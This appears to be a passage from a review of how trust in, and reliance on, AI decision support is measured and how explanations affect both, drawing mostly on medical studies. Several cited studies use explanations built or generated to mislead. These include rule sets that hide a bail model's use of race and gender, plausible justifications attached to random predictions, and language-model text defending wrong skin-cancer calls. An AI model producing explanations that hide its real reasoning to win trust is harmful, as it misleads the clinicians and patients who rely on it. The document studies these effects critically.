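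Asking people whether they would rely on an AI system doesn't reliably show whether they will. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), people read short descriptions of AI systems and said whether they would follow the recommendations. Statistical models that included trust scores explained at least 70% of the variation in these intentions, compared with 18% for actual behaviour in the fact-checking study, although the two studies also differ in other ways. McGrath and colleagues warn that people don't always act on their intentions.

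### Trust questionnaires

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated machines. Users rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable", and five are negative, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers call it the Trust in Automation Scale or the Trust between People and Automation scale.

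*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reviews several trust scales and recommends its own for systems that provide explanations. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes another common questionnaire, the Trust in Automation (TiA) scale.

| Questionnaire | Statements | What users rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | Confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity; deception, underhandedness, suspicion, wariness and harm |
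| Short form by McGrath and colleagues | 3 | Confidence, reliability and trust |
| *Metrics for Explainable AI* | 8 | Confidence, predictability, reliability, safety, speed, wariness, performance against a novice, and liking |
| Madsen–Gregor | 25 | Reliability, competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment |
| TiA | 19 | Reliability and competence, familiarity, trust, understanding, and the developers' intentions |

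Researchers have also written scales for trust in chatbots. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists one that adds the credibility of the institutions involved.

Researchers disagree about how to score the 12 statements. Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements and average all 12. Scharowski and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,485 people, who each watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems worked well and the other made obvious mistakes. Trust in the chatbot averaged 4.57 when it worked and 2.00 when it failed, so the scores do reflect performance. But the correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues had found, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the data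 better than a single score.

Users with different attitudes can get the same combined score. A new user who rates every statement 2 has little trust and little distrust, and scores 3.67. An experienced user who averages 5 on the positive statements and 6.2 on the negative ones also scores 3.67. The new user hasn't formed an opinion yet, while the experienced user may trust the system for some tasks and distrust it for others.

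McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of statements, but they still consider the overall average valid because the answers are highly consistent. Both teams concede that the groups may arise only because some statements are worded negatively. Reporting a score for each group is safer, since readers can still combine them.

The wording of some statements makes high scores hard to interpret. The scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A well-informed user of an imperfect system should disagree with that, so a rise in agreement could mean that an explanation has misled people.

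### Weight of advice

When a decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance by how far the user moves towards the system's answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation. The system advises 4, and the surgeon orders 3. The weight of advice is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the surgeon had kept to 2 units and 1 if the surgeon had ordered 4. A negative weight means the user moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means the user went past it. Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, which would give the surgeon a weight of 2.

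The weight of advice becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first answer. If a clinician first estimates that a pregnancy is at 30 weeks, the system predicts 30.1 and the clinician settles on 30.5, the weight is 5. Researchers therefore leave such cases out. Averages can also be the same for people who use advice differently. A surgeon who always moves halfway toward the recommendation has the same average as one who fully adopts half the recommendations and ignores the rest.

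For yes-or-no decisions, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. This fraction is more informative than the overall rate of agreement. If a doctor and a system already agree on 80 of 100 cases and the doctor switches in 5 of the other 20, they end up agreeing on 85% of cases, but the switch fraction is 25%.

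### Appropriate reliance

None of these measures shows whether the user was right to follow the advice. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, settle this by comparing the user's first answer and the system's answer with the truth:

- **Appropriate reliance:** the user moved towards the system's answer when it was closer to the truth, or didn't when it wasn't.
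- **Overreliance:** the user moved towards the system's answer although it was no closer to the truth.
- **Underreliance:** the user didn't move towards the system's answer although it was closer to the truth.

Here are five made-up operations:

| Units needed | First plan | Advice | Final order | Closer to the need | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | System | Appropriate reliance |
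| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | System | Underreliance |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Surgeon | Appropriate reliance |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Surgeon | Overreliance |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Surgeon | Overreliance |

The rates are 40% appropriate reliance, 40% overreliance and 20% underreliance. They depend partly on how often the system is better, so it helps to count the two kinds of case separately. The surgeon used the advice in one of the two cases where it was closer (50%) and resisted it in one of the three where it wasn't (33%).

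In the last row, the case counts as overreliance even though the final order is exactly right, because the definition depends on whether the user had good reason to move, not on whether the answer improved. A study should therefore also report the error of the final answers.

Yes-or-no decisions have similar measures. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes relative AI reliance, which is how often users who start with a wrong answer switch when the advice is correct, and relative self-reliance, which is how often users who start with a right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Both measures require users to answer before they see the advice. Otherwise, a user who would have made the same mistake as the system without its advice counts as overreliant.

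A single reliance rate that covers both correct and incorrect advice can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode incorrect advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, so there was no sign that explanations helped them catch errors.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that reliance should be judged by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, not by outcomes. Under their definition, a user overrelies only by following the system more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Suppose a doctor and a system disagree on 100 scans, and the system is right on 80 of them. If nothing in the scans indicates which 80, the doctor does best by always following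 the system. The usual definition would still count the 20 cases where the system is wrong as overreliance.

They also distinguish following the system too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the system is right on 54 of 60 clear scans and 12 of 40 blurred ones, and the doctor is right only on the rest. The best strategy is to follow the system only on clear scans, which gives 54 + 28 = 82 correct answers. A doctor who always follows it gets 66, losing 16 by relying on it too much. A doctor who follows it on a random 60% of scans gets about 53, because this doctor relies on it as often as the best strategy does, but in the wrong cases. Information about the system's accuracy might help the first doctor, while the second needs help recognizing which scans to follow it on.

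### Designing a study

The COMPOSER evaluation couldn't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. To do so, a study needs each user to answer under three conditions: without help, with the prediction alone, and with the prediction and its explanation.

The order of the conditions matters because users improve with practice or get tired. After users answer unaided, half can see the prediction alone first and half can see it with explanations first, using different cases each time. If explanations reduce the error by 2 days and practice reduces it by 1, users who get explanations last will do 3 days better with them, and users who get them first will do only 1 day better. The average of 3 and 1 is the true effect of 2 days, and half the gap between them is the effect of practice. A group that never sees explanations is also useful, because what users learn from explanations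 may carry over to later cases.

A study of reliance must include cases where the system is wrong, since otherwise researchers can't tell whether users catch errors. A system that is 95% accurate makes only about three errors in 60 cases, which is too few to measure overreliance. Researchers can add more wrong predictions, but users who see too many may learn to ignore a system that they should normally follow.

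Participants should be people who would use the system. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI system. A study also needs enough participants. Giving each person more cases can't make up for having too few people, because people differ in how they respond to advice.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends measuring trust repeatedly during a study because trust changes with experience. A three-statement scale makes this practical. Researchers should also measure attitudes, decisions and performance together, because without all three it is hard to tell why a system helped or failed to help. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured all three.

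### The ultrasound study

Nicolson and colleagues used the three-stage design with nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in the UK. The participants estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They judged 65 images in each stage, with at least 24 hours between stages.

The network compares parts of the new image with parts of images from its training data, and the display shows the matching parts with heat maps. These explanations are not feature attributions, so the results may not apply to methods such as DeepLIFT.

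| Measure | Without help | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's predicted range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
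| "I distrust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |

The prediction clearly helped. When the researchers added explanations, only confidence changed significantly. Trust fell slightly and distrust rose, but with ten participants these changes could be due to chance.

The further fall in error from 15.7 to 14.3 days could also be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues compared the stages as if different clinicians had taken part in each, although the same clinicians took part throughout. A paired comparison using their published figures for each clinician gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. If the true effect is 1.4 days, a study would need roughly 80 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

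Every clinician also went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the gains in accuracy and confidence. The researchers suggest that practice may account for the higher confidence of clinicians who didn't find the explanations helpful.

The model alone had a mean error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. In the last stage, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. But sonographers normally measure the head rather than estimate age by eye, so on a task they know well, they may be more willing to resist advice or better at recognising when it is wrong.

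Individual clinicians' results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, six made smaller errors and four made larger ones, with changes ranging from a 7.1-day reduction to a 4.6-day increase. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. That second clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who they would be.

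## Effects of explanations on trust

The ultrasound study was too small to show whether explanations change users' trust. A larger experiment on blood transfusion found that they do, but other experiments have found no effect or a fall in trust.

### Advice on blood orders

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each fictional patient, they made a decision, saw a decision support system's advice, and decided again. One version of the system gave only its result, another added a SHAP explanation, and a third added both SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Participants saw six cases per version, and the researchers varied the order of the versions.

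| Average score | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust (8–40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0–100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

All four scores rose with each addition. On the eight-statement trust scale, the average rating rose from about 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5. The increase in satisfaction with the explanation is less informative, because the first version didn't have one. Clinicians didn't find the system more complicated with a SHAP chart than without one.

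The experiment did not test the clinical interpretation without the SHAP chart, so it can't show whether the chart contributed anything once clinicians could read the interpretation. A clinical interpretation can also persuade doctors by giving sound medical reasons that the model did not use in its calculation.

Trust and acceptance didn't always rise together. In surgical departments, trust rose from 25.1 to 30.9, about as much as elsewhere, but the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, an increase that could be due to chance in a group of about 20. In emergency departments, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83.

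Acceptance is also not accuracy, so these results don't show that patients would receive more suitable amounts of blood.

### Accurate models and faithful explanations

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the quality of the model and of the explanation separately. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then labelled them again with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted four words that had influenced its prediction, four random words, or none. The influential words alone reproduced at least 97% of the predictions, compared with 64% to 74% for random words.

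Each of the 286 participants included in the analysis saw one of the nine combinations. The table shows their average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Classifier accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

In a study by Papenmeier and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy had the largest effect on trust. Adding an explanation never raised trust, and with the most accurate classifier it lowered trust even when the explanation was faithful. With the classifier that was 76% accurate, only explanations that highlighted random words lowered trust. The researchers suggest that people expect a program to reason as they do, and feel deceived when it highlights words that matter only statistically.

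The participants' behaviour didn't match their ratings. When the 97% classifier made a mistake, people who had first answered correctly switched to its wrong answer in 36% of cases when shown influential words, 17% when shown random words and 6% when shown no explanation. The group shown no explanation was the hardest to mislead, although it reported the most trust. These percentages are uncertain because each group had about 30 people and this classifier made only about one mistake per participant.

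### Text, charts and attribution methods

The choice of attribution method may matter less to users than how the results are presented. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion for QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk. They expected people to prefer occlusion because it is simpler. In the study, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students read about fictional patients and rated explanations from 0 to 10. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half also saw the occlusion results as charts, and the other half saw them as a list of sentences.

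The table shows how much higher the ratings were for occlusion than for the SHAP chart. Figures in bold are statistically significant.

| Rating | Occlusion format | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well they felt they understood it | Chart | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| How well they felt they understood it | Text | **0.80** | **0.67** |
| Trust in the explanation | Chart | 0.39 | **0.57** |
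| Trust in the explanation | Text | **0.46** | 0.23 |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content. The strongest evidence is the public's sense of understanding, which was about one point higher when occlusion results were presented as text rather than in a chart. Trust didn't differ significantly between text and chart in either group. The study also can't fully separate format from content because it had no text version of SHAP, which the researchers couldn't represent fairly in simple wording.

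People can feel that they understand an explanation without understanding it. When participants had to pick the correct definition of the percentages from four options, only the medical students judging occlusion did reliably better than guessing, and they were right only about 39% of the time.

Occlusion, the more trusted method, could also mislead a careful reader. In the occlusion text for one patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, difficulty swallowing adds 30.8 percentage points, age 28.7, indigestion 22.1, heavy smoking 17.7 and loss of appetite 11.3, while body mass index subtracts 2.2. The total is 108 points, more than three times the predicted risk. Each figure is correct for removing that feature alone, but occlusion doesn't satisfy completeness. The trust ratings don't reflect this limitation.

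Other studies also suggest that wording affects how users see an explanation. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians rated clarity at 8.1 for a system that turned SHAP output into plain language and 6.4 for a version that showed the raw output. The paper says the plain-language explanations helped clinicians grasp the "causal reasoning" behind predictions. That interpretation is risky because SHAP values alone don't establish causes.

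*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that trust rose above its baseline level whether the explanation consisted of rules, a visual display or ordinary language. However, rules raised scores on five of the six parts of the trust questionnaire, visual displays on three and language on one. The task was Bayesian optimisation, a way of choosing which settings to try next, so the results may not carry over to neural network predictions.

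### Trust in misleading explanations

An explanation can raise trust by leaving out what users would object to. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not jail terms or missed court dates.

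In the main experiment, 41 of these students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, then said whether they would trust the model enough to put it into use.

| What participants saw | Race and gender appear | Jail terms and missed court dates appear | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 2 | No | No | 70% |
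| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 88% |

Participants' trust varied with whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, and their written reasons agreed with this. With about ten people per group, the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between 10% and 70% is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers had warned all participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

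All three explanations gave the same prediction as the model for at least 97% of defendants. This is possible because other features, such as whether someone pays rent, can carry much of the same information as race and gender. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation includes the features the model uses. These explanations were sets of rules for the whole model, but an attribution can also hide a protected feature, as the earlier example of merging racial categories showed.

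Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore several explanations of the same model, including how it treated people of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish this as a remedy, but the result suggests that users should be able to ask about a particular feature instead of seeing only what the developer chose to show.

Explanations can raise trust even in a system that makes random predictions. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) asked 162 people to predict strokes, rain and the safety of drinking water with the help of a program. The program's predictions were random, and the researchers selected cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. A random half of the participants also saw a plausible justification for each prediction, for example that 86% of people with similar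 values had a low risk of stroke. These justifications were true of the data but unrelated to how the program made its predictions.

The odds of giving a higher rating to "I trust the system" were 2.7 times as high with these justifications as without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 5.3). People who saw them also more often changed their own predictions to match the program's. The program was no more accurate than a coin toss, but participants couldn't discover this because they never learned which predictions were correct.

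### The average across many studies

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, reports a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment where half the users received explanations, the same correlation would mean that the average user with an explanation trusted the system more than about 65% of users without one.

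The meta-analysis gives an I² of 78%, which means that roughly 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. With this much variation, an average can hide opposite effects. If half the studies had a correlation of 0.5 and the other half −0.1, the average would still be 0.2 but would be a poor prediction for any particular system.

A correlation across such mixed studies is also weak evidence that explanations cause trust. When users rate both how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate it highly on both, which would produce a positive correlation even if the explanations had no effect. The correlation also doesn't distinguish warranted trust from the unwarranted trust that Sadeghi and colleagues produced with random predictions.

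*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) found ten studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could increase or decrease it. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

Two of the five positive studies relied on clinicians' own accounts. In a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found the results more explainable were more inclined to trust the system. In the other study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. By contrast, an experiment that showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without annotations found little or no effect on trust. People may believe that an explanation changed their attitude even when a comparison would show no difference.

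### Why the results differ

Sadeghi and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how easily users can check the system's answers. People can usually tell whether a tweet is offensive, so their trust depends mainly on how often the classifier is right. But they can't tell whether water is safe from a list of the minerals in it, so they may treat a convincing explanation as a sign of competence. This would account for the different results for tweets and water. It also fits the transfusion experiment if clinicians couldn't easily judge how much blood a patient would need.

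The proposal is largely untested. The experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues covered only misleading explanations on tasks that are hard to check, and the other studies differ in their users, displays and trust scales as well as their tasks. A direct test would randomly assign people in one experiment to tasks that are easy or hard to check and to genuine or misleading explanations.

Users' expectations may account for more of the pattern. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and a program's rating of each. Three ratings were accurate and three were much too low. After each applicant, participants reported how closely the rating matched their expectations and how much they trusted the program. Accurate ratings reduced the mismatch by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, and each point of mismatch was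 associated with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.45, close to the total effect of accuracy on trust, 0.44. But the researchers measured mismatch and trust at the same time, so distrust could also have made people report a mismatch.

Explanations can also match or violate users' expectations. Explanations that cited random words or race violated them, while a clinical interpretation gives doctors the kind of reasons they already use. When Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 heart specialists, ten said the SHAP explanation agreed with their clinical experience, and one said its top factor was "what I would have guessed at first glance". Trust based on this kind of agreement depends on how plausible the explanation seems, not on how faithfully it describes the model.

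Hunsicker and colleagues showed participants a program's ratings of job applicants and gave half the participants a bar chart of the reasons for each rating. They hoped the charts would expose ratings that were too low, for example by showing good English skills as a disadvantage when the CV said the applicant was fluent. The charts made people feel they understood the program better, but did not make the wrong ratings more surprising.

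Some users may not read the explanation closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) began as an online study of trust, and its researchers were surprised by how little time many participants spent on the explanations. In one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, clinicians skipped explanations they found redundant, too complex or too slow to read. A study that finds no effect on trust should therefore record how long people looked at the explanation, because the remedy depends on whether they ignored it or read and rejected it.

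## Effects of explanations on decisions, and displays that help users catch errors

An explanation can improve decisions by persuading users to follow correct predictions or by helping them notice wrong ones. If it only makes users more likely to follow predictions, they also follow more wrong ones, so the effect on average accuracy depends on how often the system is right.

Suppose a user working alone is right 60% of the time and a system is right 90% of the time. If an explanation persuades the user to accept every prediction, the user's accuracy rises to 90%, but the user catches none of the system's errors.

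### Early experiments

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a system about as accurate as its users, so people couldn't gain much by copying it. On three datasets, people did better with the system's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped only when the system alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two working together.

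*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people classified texts. In the one where participants tried to spot deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved accuracy. The paper also estimates that people who made the best use of the explanations could be roughly 10% more accurate in that experiment than with the prediction alone, and 15% more accurate in the other.

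Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested heat maps on people who were classifying photographs. The heat maps were no more effective than showing the most similar training images. On a harder task, telling dog breeds apart, people with heat maps did worse than the system alone. The automatic scores used to rank attribution methods also correlated poorly with how well people and the system did together. A heat map can accurately show which pixels affected a prediction without giving the user any way to tell whether the predicted breed is right.

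Even a heat map that exposes a model's fault may not help users. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. An ordinary model with explanations raised the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while deliberately biased models seriously reduced it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, accuracy didn't recover even when explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from such a heat map, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, infer that the model is using a shortcut, and then disregard its prediction.

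### Four displays for skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays in two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published on 4 August 2026. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless nevi. The AI system was right about 10 of the 12. One group saw only its prediction and confidence. The others saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

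The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's answers without the system.

| Display | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Showing heat maps had almost the same effect as showing the prediction alone, adding 0.9 points to the gain from correct predictions and 0.7 points to the loss from wrong ones. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays. There is little sign here that heat maps helped lay people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, or that they did much harm.

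Text had a larger effect in both directions, and the extra loss from wrong predictions was statistically significant. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, gives matching figures of about 13% and 21%. GPT-4V was justifying a prediction made by a different network, so its text could sound reasonable without describing how that network worked. In one case the network misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, and the text cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a real warning sign, but lay readers couldn't judge how much it mattered for this mole.

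The text group still had the largest overall gain, because most predictions were correct. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, text would do worse than the prediction alone when the system was right less than about 58% of the time. This calculation treats all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement with the system came from recognising harmless moles.

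The second experiment asked 153 primary care physicians to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With the system, which was right in about 79% of cases, their accuracy rose by 21.5 points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with text (17.7), but this difference could be due to chance. Text helped physicians judge whether their own answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without the system.

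Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy also had little room to fall. The lay people had an easier task and started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall further.

To separate expertise from difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them, defined as people who gave correct answers only when the system was right. People who find the task hard can also meet this definition. A physician who ignored the system and was right 11.5% of the time would get two given cases wrong 78% of the time, and could then count as deferential without having followed any advice. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user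 expertise*, highlights the finding that the most deferential users did worst without help. The definition may produce part of that pattern, since less skilled users are more likely to meet it.

### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks. It reports effects in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much users differ from one another.

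| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

An effect of 0.52 means the average user who sees a prediction and an explanation does better than about 70% of users without support. An effect of 0.09 means this user does better than only about 54% of users who see the prediction alone. If users' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations to predictions raises average accuracy by about 0.9 points.

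Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as how the researchers allocated participants to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The extra gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero.

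Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. These differences could be due to chance, so they aren't a good reason for a developer to choose attributions over examples.

The meta-analysis excludes tasks with numerical answers and studies in which the same people used several displays, so it doesn't cover designs like the ultrasound and transfusion experiments in the previous two sections. It also measures overall accuracy, which can hide opposite effects for correct and wrong predictions.

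Counting positive studies gives a more favourable picture. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* lists 34 studies that examined decision-making, of which 23 found a positive effect, six a mixed one, four none and one a negative one. Such a count doesn't show how large the effects were. Only six studies in the review examined safety, of which two found a positive effect and two a negative one.

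Users can also value explanations that do little to change their results. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, and some saw heat maps and scores for regions of the face. They found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had a limited effect on their overall diagnostic performance.

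### Giving up a correct answer

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), studied how explanations might lead people to abandon correct answers. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from a system. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers altered the system's input data so that its advice was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

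On average, participants gave up a correct answer 1.0 times and corrected a wrong one 0.6 times. The advice therefore made people slightly less accurate, but these averages combine both groups, so they don't show what the explanations contributed.

The researchers used a statistical model to trace that contribution. Participants who found the system more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with giving up more correct answers. Among participants with the same levels of trust and assigned responsibility, however, those who found the system more transparent gave up fewer correct answers. In the model's units, where values near zero mean a weak relationship, the harmful routes through trust and responsibility add up to 0.43 and the helpful one is −0.26, for a net effect of 0.17 in the harmful direction.

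The evidence that the explanations themselves caused harm is weak. The explanations raised perceived transparency only a little (0.19), and the correlation between seeing them and giving up correct answers was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. Matschak and colleagues randomised the explanations but not people's attitudes, which they measured after the task. Some participants may have rated the system as competent because they had already followed its advice.

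### Step-by-step text for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found that text explanations helped experts. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without support, and the others saw the output of GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats. GPT-4 generated both the diagnoses and the text, so these explanations are not feature attributions.

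| Format | Accuracy of the model | Radiologists' gain over no support, in points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

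Radiologists with step-by-step text also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this. Radiologists with step-by-step text followed wrong diagnoses about as often as the comparison group, but were more willing to follow correct ones.

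Part of the advantage also comes from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its correct answers from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases, and one extra correct case can raise a radiologist's score by up to 5 points. On the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step text and 89.6% with little or no explanation, and the researchers found no significant effect. But this comparison excludes the cases where the support made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the diagnoses and explanations still favoured step-by-step text.

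The study shows that explanations can make experts more accurate, but it is weaker evidence that they help experts catch errors. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists could have improved their accuracy a lot just by agreeing with it more often.

The list of five diagnoses had the opposite problem. Radiologists who saw it followed most of the wrong first suggestions, even though doctors commonly consider alternatives to avoid settling on an answer too early. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of other diagnoses.

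### Answering before seeing the advice

A system can ask for the user's own answer before it shows a prediction and its explanation. The user then has an independent judgement to compare with the prediction.

In each experiment, Xu and colleagues had half the participants answer before seeing the advice. The other half saw the advice first, then reconsidered their answers after the system had hidden it. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders, differing by 0.5 points for lay people (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6) and 2.0 points for physicians (−5.0 to 9.1).

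The researchers still call their results "clear evidence" for having people answer before they see the advice, because showing the advice first led to more deferential participants and worse results when the system was wrong. The share of deferential participants rose by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among physicians who saw text. The 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, so 19 points is a difference of about four people.

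Answering before seeing the advice takes users extra time on every case. It may also make good advice less useful, because people can become attached to their first answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly improved it when they saw them afterwards.

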